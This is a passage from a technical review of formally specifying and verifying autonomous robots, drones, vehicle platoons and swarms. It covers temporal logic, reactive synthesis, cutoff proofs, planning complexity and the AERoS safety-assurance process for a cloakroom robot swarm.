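Engineers often write such conditions in temporal logic, which adds symbols for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every moment from now on" and F means "at some moment from now on", with a time limit if needed. *ProbGuard* (2025), a paper on monitoring, includes a traffic law that in simplified form reads

G((green light ∧ no obstacle) → F[0,100] moving)

where ∧ means "and". Whenever the light is green and the road is clear, the car must start within 100 units of time. The five-second deadline for moving back to the left has the same form.

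Software can try to build a controller automatically from a specification in this language, a process called reactive synthesis. The software treats the problem as a game between the environment and the controller. At each step, the environment determines what the sensors detect, and the controller determines what the motors do. The controller wins if it satisfies the specification whatever the environment does.

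No controller can guarantee that the warehouse robot described by Abeywickrama and colleagues will avoid walls if the walls are free to move, because a wall could hit the robot even when it stands still. A controller can guarantee this once the engineer assumes that walls stay in place from one step to the next. But the robot could then avoid walls by standing still forever, so the engineer also has to require it to deliver something. An air traffic control system could likewise prevent every collision by grounding every aircraft, so Fisher and colleagues, in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, want regulators to state how much traffic such a system must handle.

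Abeywickrama and colleagues credit the wall example to Maoz and Ringert (2018), in *On the Software Engineering Challenges of Applying Reactive Synthesis to Robotics*. The robot in that paper is a Lego forklift, and the stations where it collects and drops cargo must not move. Maoz and Ringert began with five plain-English requirements, all about the forklift, but the complete specification had twelve requirements on the forklift and nine assumptions about its surroundings. Controllers built from earlier versions broke the lifting mechanism by trying to lift cargo that was already raised, because those versions did not forbid it.

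One of the five requirements was never to drop cargo at the station where the forklift picked it up. In temporal logic it became

G((lifting ∧ ¬dropping) → (¬dropping W (away ∧ ¬dropping)))

where ¬ means "not", "away" means that the forklift is not at a station, and W means that the condition on its left holds until the one on its right does, or forever if that never happens. Suppose the forklift lifts a crate at station A, drives down the aisle and drops the crate at station B. From the moment of lifting, the formula forbids dropping until the forklift is away from a station. The aisle satisfies that, so the drop at B is allowed. If the forklift drops the crate before leaving A, it violates the formula.

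If the forklift lifts the crate at A, drives round the aisle and drops the crate back at A, it breaks the English requirement but satisfies the formula. The forklift's sensor detects whether it is at a station but not which one, so the formula can only require it to leave the station. A model checker would correctly confirm that the forklift meets this specification.

Contradictory requirements are easy to find because the software reports them. For example, if the forklift must drive forward whenever nothing is in the way and stop whenever someone presses the emergency button, no controller can do both when someone presses the button on a clear floor. But suppose the engineer assumes that the forklift will always find a station eventually, and that the station sensor's reading does not change while the forklift stands still. A controller can then stop between stations and stay there. This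 makes the first assumption false, so the specification no longer requires the forklift to deliver anything. Maoz and Ringert consider this potentially worse than a contradiction, because the engineer gets a working controller and no hint of a problem until testing or later.

Assuming that walls stay still is reasonable, but many similar assumptions about people would be false. In an example from *Adapting to the Behavior of Environments with Bounded Memory* (2021), no controller can keep a robot out of a person's lane, because the person can always move into the robot's lane. In *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (2024), a robot detects when an assumption is violated during a task, relaxes the assumption to allow for what it has just observed, and acquires new skills to finish the task. In *Using Reactive Synthesis*, Ma'ayan and Maoz (2023)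 found that automatic synthesis had clear benefits for certain tasks, but that contradictory specifications and long running times were holding it back.

### Reactions, rules and principles

An agent sometimes has a good reason to break a rule, as when a car ought to cut in front of a lorry. Fisher and colleagues allow for such decisions by dividing an agent's behaviour into three layers. The reactions layer responds directly to the surroundings, as an autopilot does. The rules layer follows explicit instructions, such as the rules of the air. The principles layer, which corresponds to what pilots call airmanship, handles situations that the rules do not cover or in which following them would do harm.

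Staying level in a gust is a reaction for the lone medicine drone, and landing at an approved site while it has enough charge is a rule. If the drone cannot avoid crashing, it may have to choose between a crowded street and an empty area it is forbidden to enter. Fisher and colleagues use a similar case and conclude that the aircraft should warn air traffic control and enter the forbidden area.

Separating the layers lets engineers use a different method for each. Reactions involve continuous quantities such as speed and tilt, while rules usually involve a limited number of distinct situations, which suits an automatic search. The method for checking principles depends on how the developer built the agent. If the program represents the agent's priorities explicitly, engineers can check why the agent makes a choice. They can then distinguish a car that speeds because it has the wrong speed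 limit from one that speeds to avoid an accident. Otherwise, they can only put the agent in difficult scenarios and see what it does.

Fisher and colleagues suggest working out what each layer should contain by starting with what a person must show to get a licence for the same job, then adding whatever examiners take for granted. For example, no rule requires a pilot to keep checking that the aircraft has both wings, because any pilot would notice if one came off. Software might detect only that the aircraft had become unstable, and keep choosing manoeuvres that need two wings.

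### What each method can establish

Fisher and colleagues also compare the main verification methods. The table follows their 2020 comparison but leaves out static analysis, in which a tool looks for common bugs in a program without running it.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What the result does not cover | Where it fits best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model checking | A model of the system and a property, usually in temporal logic | Confirmation that the property always holds in the model, or a step-by-step route to a violation | Anything that the model omits or gets wrong | Rules; principles, if the program represents them explicitly |
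| Theorem proving | A theorem about the system, its definitions and axioms, and a proof that a person guides | A proof that software has checked | Cases in which the axioms are false | Rules and reactions |
| Runtime verification | Data from the system as it runs, and a property | A series of verdicts, each with a time | Every other run, and what to do about a violation | Rules and reactions; some monitors for principles |
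| Testing | A working program and a set of test cases | A pass or fail for each case | Every case that nobody tried | Reactions and rules |

The drone's landing rule shows how the methods differ. Suppose the route has four legs, with landing sites at the start, the middle and the end. The battery holds five units of charge, and a leg uses one unit in calm air and two in a headwind. The developer's rule lets the drone leave a site if it has at least one unit for each leg to the next site.

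A model checker tries every combination of position, charge and wind, and finds a violation. After two calm legs, the drone leaves the middle site with three units, meets a headwind on both remaining legs and runs out before the clinic. The developer changes the rule to two units per leg, and the model checker finds no more violations. If the developer also checks whether the drone can reach the clinic to deliver the antivenom, the model checker finds that the safer rule makes this impossible. Even after two calm legs, the drone has only three units left, and it now needs four to leave the middle site. It needs a battery that holds at least six units, or eight if it must get through a headwind all the way.

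This model has only 30 combinations of position and charge, though a second drone would raise the number to 900. Theorem proving can cover all battery sizes and distances at once. If the drone uses at most c units of charge on any kilometre, and leaves with at least c units for every kilometre to the next site, it cannot run out on the way. This proof is short, but proofs about real software are much longer, and Fisher and colleagues rated theorem proving as the method that required the most experience from its users. If a storm makes the drone use more than c units per kilometre, an axiom is false and the proof no longer applies to the flight.

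Runtime verification can catch that, because the drone can measure its consumption and raise an alarm when it exceeds c. But runtime verification does not by itself determine how the system should respond. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a monitor that detects that a car's brakes have weakened. Engineers have to specify and verify the car's response separately, which might be to brake earlier, avoid more hazardous conditions or stop altogether. Runtime verification is also unsuitable where a single violation is unacceptable, since it may only detect the violation as it happens.

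Harper and colleagues tested a simulated car that pulled out to pass a parked vehicle while another car came towards it, with both cars moving at 25 mph. In three runs the oncoming car was 76, 58 and 36 metres away when the manoeuvre began. The first run ended safely, the second was a near miss of less than a metre, and the third was a head-on collision. They checked each distance against the room needed for a relaxed, a normal and an aggressive overtake. The near miss failed the check for a normal overtake, which is roughly what the car was doing, but passed the check for an aggressive one. A tester who does not know what the car intends could therefore pass the near miss by assuming an aggressive overtake. If the tester cautiously assumes a relaxed overtake, all three runs fail, including the one that ended safely.

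The simulated road was straight, so the oncoming car was always visible. To try their checks on real traffic, Harper and colleagues used a video in which a human driver starts to overtake and an oncoming car then appears from behind a dip and a slight bend. About six seconds into the manoeuvre, three of the four checks switched from "pass" to "fail". Because of light rain and the small size of the oncoming car in the image, these checks returned to "pass" for a few frames before settling on "fail". An autonomous car that used the checks to decide whether to abandon the manoeuvre would have to handle such brief reversals.

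The car industry usually tests fixed scenarios. *SUNRISE* (2026), a European project to harmonise safety assurance for automated vehicles, also organises its evidence partly around scenarios. *MakSafe* (Labzhaniia, Deantoni and colleagues, 2026) instead checks several possible futures of one scene. In its example, a car travelling at 5 metres per second reaches a fork with another car 5.5 metres ahead in each lane, and the rule is that a collision must be more than two seconds away. Going right breaks the rule because the car on that side is travelling at 2 metres per second, so the gap would close in about 1.8 seconds. Going left is safe because the car on that side is also travelling at 5 metres per second, so the gap would never close.

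One check takes well under a millisecond, so a car could repeat it as the traffic changes. But the software explores only the car's own choices and holds the other vehicles' accelerations constant. If the driver on the left brakes at 3 metres per second squared just after the check, the gap closes in about 1.9 seconds and going left breaks the rule too.

### Components that learn

A developer can verify the landing rule because someone wrote it down. But many agents also contain components that learned their behaviour from examples or practice. Abeywickrama and colleagues mention drones that use machine learning to land like a perching bird in uncertain winds, and ask how to specify what such a drone should do in situations its training did not cover.

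One answer is to specify where the learned behaviour must stop. The developer might allow the drone to use its learned landing only in winds below 10 metres per second. Above that, a conventional program takes over, climbs away and flies to an approved site. The developer still has to test the learned landing in permitted winds, but for stronger winds has to verify only the wind sensor, the switch and the conventional program. This works if the drone measures something that reveals the unfamiliar situation. A wind limit does not help if someone has covered the landing site with a loose plastic sheet. Leahy and colleagues add that a system has to distinguish between leaving the conditions it was built for and having a wrong model of those conditions. They argue that existing methods for detecting unfamiliar data were not designed to do this.

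Developers have more guidance within the training conditions. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) describes AMLAS, a six-stage process for assuring learned components. Developers turn safety requirements into requirements for the component's performance and robustness, and gather evidence while they build it. They return to earlier stages if the results show a need to. SCSC (2020), a British network of safety engineers, describes keeping a set of verification data for use independently of the development team, so that a component can be tested on examples its developers did not choose.

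AMLAS applies to components that learn from labelled examples before they go into use. An agent that keeps learning afterwards is harder to assure. Conventional standards expect engineers to fix the requirements, design the system, build it, test it and then release it. If the drone adjusts its landing after every delivery, the version that passed the tests may no longer exist after the first flight. The requirements can also change, for example if the clinic moves its landing site to a roof.

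The simplest solution is to switch off learning before release. The test results still apply, but the drone cannot adapt to a new wind pattern. The developer could instead test every update before the drone uses it, which is feasible for one update a month but not for one after each flight. Or the drone could keep learning while a fixed monitor overrides it whenever it exceeds certain limits. The safety case would then depend mainly on the monitor and on whether the limits are strict enough.

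Abeywickrama and colleagues want certification to continue while such systems are in use. Leahy and colleagues suggest that a system might track its own evidence, warn its users when something it has learned weakens that evidence, and perhaps rerun the tests itself. The component that reruns the tests would then need to be verified too.

*Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) argues that two established car standards are insufficient at SAE levels 3 to 5: ISO 26262, which addresses hardware and software failures, and ISO 21448, which addresses functions that are inadequate even when nothing has failed. The paper recommends adding UL 4600, which guides developers through a safety case, and ISO 5083 (*Road vehicles*, first edition, 2025), which covers the design, verification and validation of automated driving systems.

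### Two assumptions about everyone else

The methods so far treat other agents as part of the environment. Labzhaniia and colleagues let one car choose its lane and only predict what the others will do. The SCSC guidance likewise focuses on a "platform", typically an individual vehicle rather than a swarm. The developer of a single car has to make reasonable assumptions about other traffic, but does not have to show that other manufacturers' cars satisfy them. The developer of a whole fleet does have to show this for its own vehicles, because their behaviour can make the assumptions false. For example, each drone may be safe only as long as its neighbours hold their course, while they all run software that changes course in a storm.

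The single-agent case also assumes that safe operation does not require a person. When the medicine drone meets wind it cannot handle, it flies to a landing site without a pilot having to answer an alarm. Some cars instead alert a driver to take back control, so their developers must show that the driver will be awake, understand the alert and have enough time to act on it.

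## How do specification and proof change for a group of agents?

Suppose a developer has proved that a medicine delivery drone avoids any aircraft that holds its course. Two of these drones meet head-on above a ridge. Because they run the same software, both swerve towards the open valley and collide. Each drone met its specification, which covered only aircraft that hold their course.

The developer can add a rule that every drone swerves to its own right, which sends drones that meet head-on to opposite sides. Proving that this works means analysing two drones at once. A requirement can apply to each drone ("every drone lands with charge to spare"), to each pair ("no two drones come within fifty metres of each other"), or to the whole group ("the swarm stays connected"). A swarm is connected if a message can get from any drone to any other, passing through drones in between if necessary.

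Connectivity is a property of the whole swarm, whereas a single robot can only have neighbours, meaning other robots within radio range. If each of twenty robots has a neighbour, the swarm may consist of ten separate pairs. If each has at least ten neighbours, the swarm must be connected. Otherwise some separate group would have at most ten robots, each with at most nine neighbours. But this requirement keeps the robots close together, and whether it guarantees connectivity depends on the size of the swarm. Two hundred robots with ten neighbours each could be in ten separate clusters of twenty.

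The number of robots that a percentage limit allows also depends on the size of the swarm. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, require that fewer than 10 percent of a swarm's robots stand still outside the delivery area at any time. This limit allows no stationary robots there in their swarm of five, but would allow up to 19 in a swarm of 200.

### Teams, fleets and swarms

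A small fixed team is the easiest kind of group to verify. The developer knows how many agents there are and what each one does, and can sometimes check every combination of their states.

In a centrally controlled fleet, the agents send their information to one computer, the planner, which decides what each should do. Twenty drones under one planner are much like a single agent. The developer can prove that the planner never gives conflicting orders, and then that each drone carries out its orders. The proof applies only while the drones are in contact with the planner.

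A swarm has no central controller. The 2018 survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* describes swarm robots as numerous, adaptive, rather incapable on their own, and able to communicate locally. The developer may not know how many robots there will be, and the number changes whenever one breaks down.

Rossi, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2018), in *Review of Multi-Agent Algorithms for Collective Behavior*, call one compromise a "shared-world" approach. Every agent sends its information to every other, and each computes the whole group's plan. This removes the central computer, but it requires a lot of communication, and every agent has to solve the full problem.

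Rossi and colleagues found that very few methods of controlling groups had been used in the field rather than only in simulations, laboratories and demonstrations. Those few either exchanged very simple information, such as the agents' locations, or relied on central control. The researchers suggest this may be because the behaviour of a group without central control is hard to certify.

### Emergent behaviour in temporal logic

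Engineers have looked for a formal language for swarms since at least the early 2000s. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022) describes a 2004 study of several candidate languages for a proposed space mission that would use a swarm. The study concluded that none had everything needed to assure the swarm's behaviour.

Winfield and colleagues (2005) and Dixon and colleagues (2011, with a longer version in 2012) used temporal logic, which can express "always" and "eventually", for both the individual robots and the whole swarm. Researchers have used this approach to study the alpha algorithm, which is meant to keep a swarm together. Each robot drives straight ahead and counts its neighbours. If the count falls below a threshold, called alpha, the robot turns round. When it has enough neighbours again, it sets off in a random direction.

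With alpha set to 1, a possible specification for each robot i is

G F linked(i)

which means that at every moment, robot i will have a neighbour either then or later. This is much weaker than "the swarm stays connected". It allows a robot to be alone for an hour, and it allows four robots to split into two pairs that never meet again.

The algorithm can fail even this weak specification. Suppose two robots are driving in single file, with the front one at the limit of radio range. The front robot pulls slightly further ahead, the link breaks, and both robots turn round. The rear robot is now in front, and the other follows at the same speed, just out of range. If nothing gets in their way, they stay out of range forever.

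A simulation in which the robots always move in step would miss this failure because the gap would never grow. A model checker would find it by checking every order of moves that the model allows.

But the early studies could do this only for tiny swarms. Dixon and colleagues considered two or three robots, according to Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* covers a series of studies that modelled each robot's controller, including its random choices, very close to the real program, and in which model checking was feasible only for fewer than four robots.

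### How the number of states grows

If each agent has s possible states, n agents have sⁿ joint states, so twenty agents with ten states each have 10²⁰ joint states. A computer that checked a billion of these per second would take about 3,000 years to check them all. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only three more agents in the same time.

If the agents are identical, it may be enough to know how many are in each state. To count the possibilities, imagine twenty dots in a row, with nine dividers that separate them into ten groups. The row has 29 places, and choosing nine of them for the dividers fixes the size of every group. The general formula is

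C(n + s − 1, s − 1)

and here C(29, 9) is 10,015,005. The same computer could check these in about a hundredth of a second. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues use this method, called counting abstraction, for their five robots with six states each. It reduces 7,776 joint states to 252.

Counts don't record which agent is which. Suppose three drones share a charger, so that one is always charging while two wait. The counts are the same whether all three take turns fairly or two alternate and the third never charges. Counts also don't show whether the drone that reached the clinic was the one carrying the antivenom. A drone with a weaker battery is not identical to the others, so it needs a separate count.

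Counting also loses the agents' positions, unless the developer makes position part of the state. If each drone can be in any of 100 map squares as well as any of the ten original states, it has 1,000 states. Counting then leaves about 5 × 10⁴¹ possibilities for twenty drones, far more than the 10²⁰ that made counting necessary. This seriously limits its use for a requirement like "the swarm stays connected", which depends on which drones are near each other.

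Some models go further and track only the average number of agents in each state. An average of 0.5 drones on a landing pad could mean that two drones are on it a quarter of the time and none are the rest of the time, so the average cannot be used to prove that two drones never share a pad.

### Proofs for any number of agents

A proof about twenty drones no longer applies when the hospital buys another, so the developer might want to prove a property for every possible number of drones. One such property, from *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), is that no two drones are ever in a restricted area together.

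Apt and Kozen showed in 1986 that no algorithm can settle such questions for all systems, even if each agent has only finitely many states. Bloem, Jacobs and colleagues explain in *Decidability in Parameterized Verification* that proofs of such results usually use a two-counter machine, a simple computer with a fixed program and two counters that can go up, go down or be tested for zero. As with Turing machines, no algorithm can tell, for every such machine, whether it will ever stop.

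In the proof, one agent runs the machine's program and n others together store its counters. They can store numbers up to n, which is enough to simulate n steps. If the machine stops, a large enough group will simulate its run to the end. An algorithm that could check "the first agent never reaches the stop state" for every size of group could therefore determine whether the machine stops, which no algorithm can do in general.

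Every group here is finite, unlike the unlimited line of robots in the proof by Dudek and colleagues, and a computer could in principle check any one group. The difficulty is checking all the groups at once.

Some restricted kinds of system are easier. Bloem and colleagues survey many of them, including these three, in which the agents are identical or belong to a few fixed types.

| How agents communicate | Can software always determine whether an agent can reach a bad state? | Can it always determine whether something keeps happening forever? |
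| --- | --- | --- |
| Two at a time, between any two agents | Yes | Yes |
| By broadcasts that every agent receives | Yes | No |
| By broadcasts that only nearby agents receive, where chains of agents can be any length | No | No |

Limiting the radio range thus makes the general problem harder, although local communication is a defining feature of a swarm. "No" means that no single method works for every system of that kind, but an engineer may still find a proof for a particular one.

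Whether software can check a group's safety also depends on when its agents move. In *Parameterized Verification of Algorithms for Oblivious Robots on a Ring*, Sangnier, Sznajder and colleagues (2017) studied simple robots that move between a finite number of places arranged in a circle. Software can check safety for circles of every size if the robots move in step, but not in general if they move at different times. The researchers also note that proofs by hand for such robots have been prone to errors.

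One way to prove a property for any number of agents is to find a cutoff, which is a group size where a proof for that size also holds for all larger groups. Suppose drones in a ring pass around a permission to land, and only the drone that holds it may land. *Reactive Synthesis* (2018) gives cutoffs for rings of this type, from earlier work by Emerson and Namjoshi. The cutoff is two for a property of each drone, three for a property of neighbouring drones, and four for a property of any two drones. Proving that no two drones ever land at once in a ring of four therefore proves it for every larger ring.

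Roughly, the drones that the property does not mention matter only because they hold the permission for a while and then pass it on, so one drone can stand in for a whole stretch of the ring. If the property concerns two drones that are not neighbours, there is a stretch on each side, so two drones and two stand-ins make four in total. But if the permission also carries a message that drones can change, software can no longer settle every case.

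*Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2013) gives even smaller cutoffs for one class of identical agents. In the paper's example, each robot moves along its own track and has to stop at position 2, 3 or 4. Its position sensor can be wrong by one in either direction, so it stops as soon as the sensor reads 3 or more. The robots advance together, one position at a time.

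One property to check is that a robot that has stopped "knows" that every other robot is between positions 2 and 4, meaning that this is true in every situation the system can reach in which the stopped robot's own state is the same. An ordinary model checker took 18 seconds for 30 robots (about 10²⁷ joint states) and more than 14 minutes for 60 robots (about 10⁵⁷). It could handle this many states because it stores large sets of them in a compressed form instead of visiting them one by one. With 90 robots, it had not finished building the model after an hour.

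For this class of systems, the cutoff is the number of agents that the property mentions, here two. Checking two robots took less than a tenth of a second and proved the property for any number of robots. A similar check showed that a robot that has stopped does not know whether the others have stopped, because their sensors may read differently.

To prove that the cutoff works, Kouvaros and Lomuscio show that two robots can do exactly the same things whether or not others are present. The proof ignores any other robots or, if there are none, adds some that copy the first robot. This works because each agent either acts without changing any other agent's state or takes the same action as all the others at once. Drones that compete for landing space do not meet this condition. If a site has room for two drones, a test with only two cannot show what happens when a third tries to land.

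A property of a whole swarm, such as staying connected, also doesn't fit, because it cannot be reduced to a statement about a fixed number of robots. More generally, *Regular Model Checking Approach to Knowledge Reasoning over Parameterized Systems (technical report)* (2021) points out that most cutoff methods need tuning for each class of systems. It proposes a fully automatic alternative, but that method may run forever.

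Another way to cover groups of every size is to count agents only roughly. Pnueli, Xu and Zuck proposed in 2002 that a model should record whether each state contains no agents, one, or more than one. With ten states, this gives at most 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, however many agents there are. When an agent leaves a state that had more than one, the model has to allow for either one or several remaining, so it may include events that could never happen in the real group. If the model contains no violation, neither does the group, but a violation in the model may be a false alarm.

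In *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015) use counting to check swarms of any size, with fewer restrictions than earlier methods, and try it on the alpha algorithm. In *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms* (2015), they give a procedure for checking whether a swarm has an emergent property and apply it to the related beta algorithm. In that algorithm, a robot that loses contact with another turns back if too few of its remaining neighbours are still in contact with the other robot. This makes the swarm less likely to split where only one robot connects two halves.

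*A counter abstraction technique for verifying properties of probabilistic swarm systems* (Lomuscio and Pirovano, 2022) extends counting to robots that behave randomly. The general problem is again undecidable, so the procedure cannot decide every case.

### Planning for two agents

Adding a second agent makes it harder to find the best rules for the agents, as well as to check rules already given. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013; journal version 2002) compares three planning problems. Each has a fixed number of steps, and the agents share a goal.

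| Who plans for what | Complexity class | Time in the worst case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One agent that observes everything relevant | P-complete | Polynomial |
| One agent with partial information | PSPACE-complete | Exponential with known exact methods |
| Two or more agents, each with its own partial information | NEXP-complete | Certainly more than polynomial; probably doubly exponential |

Exponential time grows like 2ⁿ and doubly exponential time like 2 to the power 2ⁿ. For n = 5, the first is 32 and the second is about 4.3 billion.

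A single agent can choose its next action from what it has observed so far. Two agents that cannot share their observations must each allow for everything the other might have seen. For example, with two drones, the best action for the first after it sees fog depends on what the second will do in fog, rain or sunshine. The second drone's best actions depend on what the first would do in each kind of weather, including weather the first hasn't seen, so the planner has to choose the actions for all these cases together.

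Bernstein and colleagues prove the result with a tiling puzzle in which only certain types of tile may be next to each other, and one corner must have a fixed tile. The environment picks two squares of a large grid at random and shows one to each agent. Each agent names a tile for its square without knowing the other square. They lose if they break the corner rule, name different tiles for the same square, or name tiles that do not fit together for adjacent squares. They can be sure of never losing only if they agree beforehand on a tiling for the entire grid. Choosing two squares on a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 takes 40 random bits, so a planning problem with about 40 steps can encode a puzzle with more than a million squares.

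This is the worst case for finding the best plan, but a developer may be satisfied with a good plan that is easy to check. The extra difficulty also disappears if the agents can share all their observations instantly and without penalty, because a planner can then treat them as one agent. This favours central control if the radio link is dependable.

### A platoon proved in two parts

A platoon is a line of vehicles in which a person drives the first and the others follow automatically. In *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016) verified part of such a system by splitting the proof.

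To join in front of a lorry that is already in the platoon, a vehicle sends a request to the leader. The leader tells the lorry to increase the gap ahead of it from about 5 metres to about 17, then agrees to the request. The joining driver changes lanes by hand. Automatic speed control brings the vehicle closer to the one in front, and automatic steering takes over when they are less than 20 metres apart. Finally, the lorry closes the gap to the new vehicle.

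No vehicle should change lanes before there is a gap for it. The software of one vehicle cannot guarantee this, because the joining vehicle does not control the gap and the lorry does not control the joining vehicle. But the requirement follows from two simpler ones:

- A vehicle never starts to change lanes unless its software has recorded the leader's agreement.
- No vehicle receives the leader's agreement until the lorry has opened the gap.

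Kamali and colleagues checked the first on one vehicle's actual decision-making program. This took about 12 hours, so checking the whole platoon's programs together was infeasible. They checked the second on a simplified model of a leader and three followers, which took less than 3 seconds.

They also proved that the two kinds of check can be combined. Let A₁ and A₂ be the decision-making programs of two vehicles, V₁ and V₂ the rest of each vehicle and its surroundings, and C the communication between them. A prime (′) marks a simplified version, and ∥ means "running together with". If

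V₁′ ∥ A₁ ∥ C′ ⊨ φₐ

V₂′ ∥ A₂ ∥ C′ ⊨ φₐ

V₁ ∥ A₁′ ∥ C ∥ A₂′ ∥ V₂ ⊨ φₜ

then the complete system satisfies both φₐ, the properties of the decisions, and φₜ, the properties that involve timing or several vehicles.

The simplified surroundings in the first two lines have no time limits, so a message that arrives within three seconds in the real surroundings may take any length of time in the simplified ones. The program can do everything in the simplified surroundings that it can do in the real ones, and perhaps more, so a proof that it never misbehaves in the simplified surroundings also holds in the real ones. The third line replaces each program with a simple machine that sends and receives the same messages.

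The method requires each property to be about either a program's decisions or timing. "The vehicle finishes within five seconds, and its software has recorded that it started" can be split into one property of each kind, but "Within five seconds, the software records that it started" cannot. A rule that every vehicle must register an emergency braking message within half a second could not be split either, so a developer would need another way to prove it.

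The proof also leaves out some important parts of the system. Kamali and colleagues did not verify the controllers that keep the vehicles apart, which they left to the standard methods of control engineering. The program also omitted procedures for delayed messages, such as dissolving the platoon if the delay is too long. When they added these procedures, the model checker could not verify any property. The model represents the driver who changes lanes only as a delay of 15 to 25 seconds, although it allows the change to take too long.

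They built the simplified model by hand, so the proof also depends on the model matching the program. They report that joining takes between 50 and 90 seconds in the model, but the times they give for the individual steps add up to between 30 and 70. There may be a good reason for the 20-second difference, but the paper does not give one.

*Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (2018) later divided the problem into three parts instead of two. Splitting the problem suits a platoon because the vehicles have definite roles and coordinate through the leader. It would be harder in a swarm where any robot may affect any other.

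### Sharing observations

Agents can also correct each other's mistakes. In *Collaborative Trustworthiness for Good Decision Making in Autonomous Systems*, Saidi, Schmickler and colleagues (2025) consider four cars at a junction that tell each other whether they have detected a pedestrian. The cars could adopt the majority's answer, but the researchers found that this does not necessarily make them more reliable.

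For example, suppose one car has a clear view and is right 95 percent of the time, while two others are far away and are right 60 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right only about 82 percent of the time, so the first car would do better to ignore the vote.

Saidi and colleagues therefore rank the cars by qualities such as their distance from the pedestrian and their angle of view. One car counts as an expert for another only if it is at least as good in every respect. If one is closer and the other has a better angle, neither is an expert for the other. They found that even with such rankings, collaboration does not always increase reliability, and that its effect depends heavily on the quality of the group.

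The rule for combining reports also needs careful specification. In Saidi and colleagues' formula, a car changes its answer from "true" to "false" if all the experts it consults report "false", and otherwise keeps its answer. If the statement is "there is a pedestrian", the car can dismiss a pedestrian it has detected but can never learn of one it has missed. Yet the paper lists correcting missed detections as one of the benefits of sharing reports. The formula is much safer if the statement is "the road is clear", because the experts can then only make the car more cautious.

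No rule for combining reports helps if all the cars make the same mistake. If a parked van hides the pedestrian from all of them, each will report that the road is clear.

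## What evidence can show that a swarm is safe?

A proof about a group of agents applies to a model of the group, and most models leave out slipping wheels, weak batteries and people who step backwards without looking. A developer who wants to run a swarm among the public also needs evidence about these things. Researchers have worked through one such case in detail, a public cloakroom where small wheeled robots take, store and return visitors' coats.

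*AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses the cloakroom as an example to set out a process for assuring emergent behaviour. The cloakroom is meant for events with 50 to 10,000 visitors. Existing robot standards deal with one machine at a time, so they don't cover hazards such as six robots stopping in the same doorway when each is working normally.

### Six stages

AERoS adapts AMLAS, the process for assuring components that learn. The cloakroom robots need not learn, but in both kinds of system nobody directly programs the behaviour that matters. The developer can only specify the required result, build a system, and check whether it produces that result.

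*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car that must identify pedestrians when it is 50 metres from a crossing. For the image software, this becomes a requirement that the box it draws round a pedestrian be at most 10 percent larger than the smallest box that would fit. In the cloakroom, the hazard is that robots block a route people need, and one resulting requirement limits the share of robots that stand still.

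| Stage | What the developer starts with | What the developer produces | What changes from AMLAS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Scope | Safety requirements for the whole system; descriptions of the room, the robots and the intended group behaviour | Safety requirements for the swarm | The subject is a group's behaviour instead of one component |
| 2. Safety requirements | The output of stage 1 | Measurable requirements, checked by review and simulation | Performance and robustness become performance, adaptability, human safety and environment |
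| 3. Data | The measurable requirements | Limits on what each robot can know; test environments; measures of success | Data for training become data that robots sense and that tests record |
| 4. Group behaviour | The requirements, test environments and measures | Rules for each robot, with a log of design decisions and test results | The developer may design the rules by hand, copy them from nature or evolve them |
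| 5. Verification | The requirements, the rules and a set of test scenarios | A log of results for each requirement | The methods must cover interactions between robots |
| 6. Deployment | The verified rules and the descriptions from stage 1 | A working swarm, a log of expected errors and the results of realistic tests | The developer installs rules on many robots instead of one model in one system |

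As in AMLAS, the developer fills in a template for part of the safety case at each stage and can return to earlier stages. In the AMLAS version of the first template, the claim is that the component meets its safety requirements in the environment described. The correctness of those requirements is an assumption, and the evidence for it belongs in the safety case for the whole system.

No formal method can find all the hazards for stage 1. Winfield and Nembrini (2005), in *Safety in Numbers*, recommend brainstorming hazards, even implausible ones. Hunt and Hauert (2020), in *A checklist for safe robot swarms*, offer ten questions. Six of these form three pairs, each covering the same danger first for one robot and then for the swarm. They apply the list to 100 small floating robots that monitor pollution in a harbour. One of these robots is too small to damage a boat, but the swarm might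 damage one if all the robots gathered in one place.

The adaptation fits least well at stage 3. AMLAS requires separate data for development, internal testing and verification. AERoS replaces these with test environments, measures of success and requirements such as a maximum radio range of 5 metres between robots. Abeywickrama and colleagues want varied test environments, but they do not explicitly ask for any that the designers have not seen. Without those, a designer could tune the robots to the test environments and learn little about how they would behave elsewhere.

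The choice of method at stage 5 depends on the requirement. A robot with half its wheels broken moves in ways that are hard to model, so Abeywickrama and colleagues suggest testing it in simulation or on real hardware. They suggest a probabilistic model for the time that robots spend standing still. Stage 6 takes place in a controlled space, such as a storage area away from emergency routes, and the tester must be able to shut down the entire swarm.

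### Where the numbers come from

These are some of the example requirements for the cloakroom.

| What the requirement limits | Limit |
| --- | --- |
| Collisions at more than 0.5 metres per second | Fewer than one a day without faults, or two a day with faults |
| Robots that have stood still for over 10 seconds outside the delivery site | Fewer than 10 percent of the swarm |
| Speed within 3 metres of a visitor | Less than 0.25 metres per second |
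| Speed within 2 metres of a trained worker | Less than 0.5 metres per second |
| Occasions when a robot comes within 2 metres of a person | Fewer than 10 in 1,000 seconds, for the whole swarm without faults |
| Effects when 10 percent of the robots lose all communication | Less than 0.1 percent more high-speed collisions; less than 10 percent more robots standing still; less than 10 percent more encounters with people |

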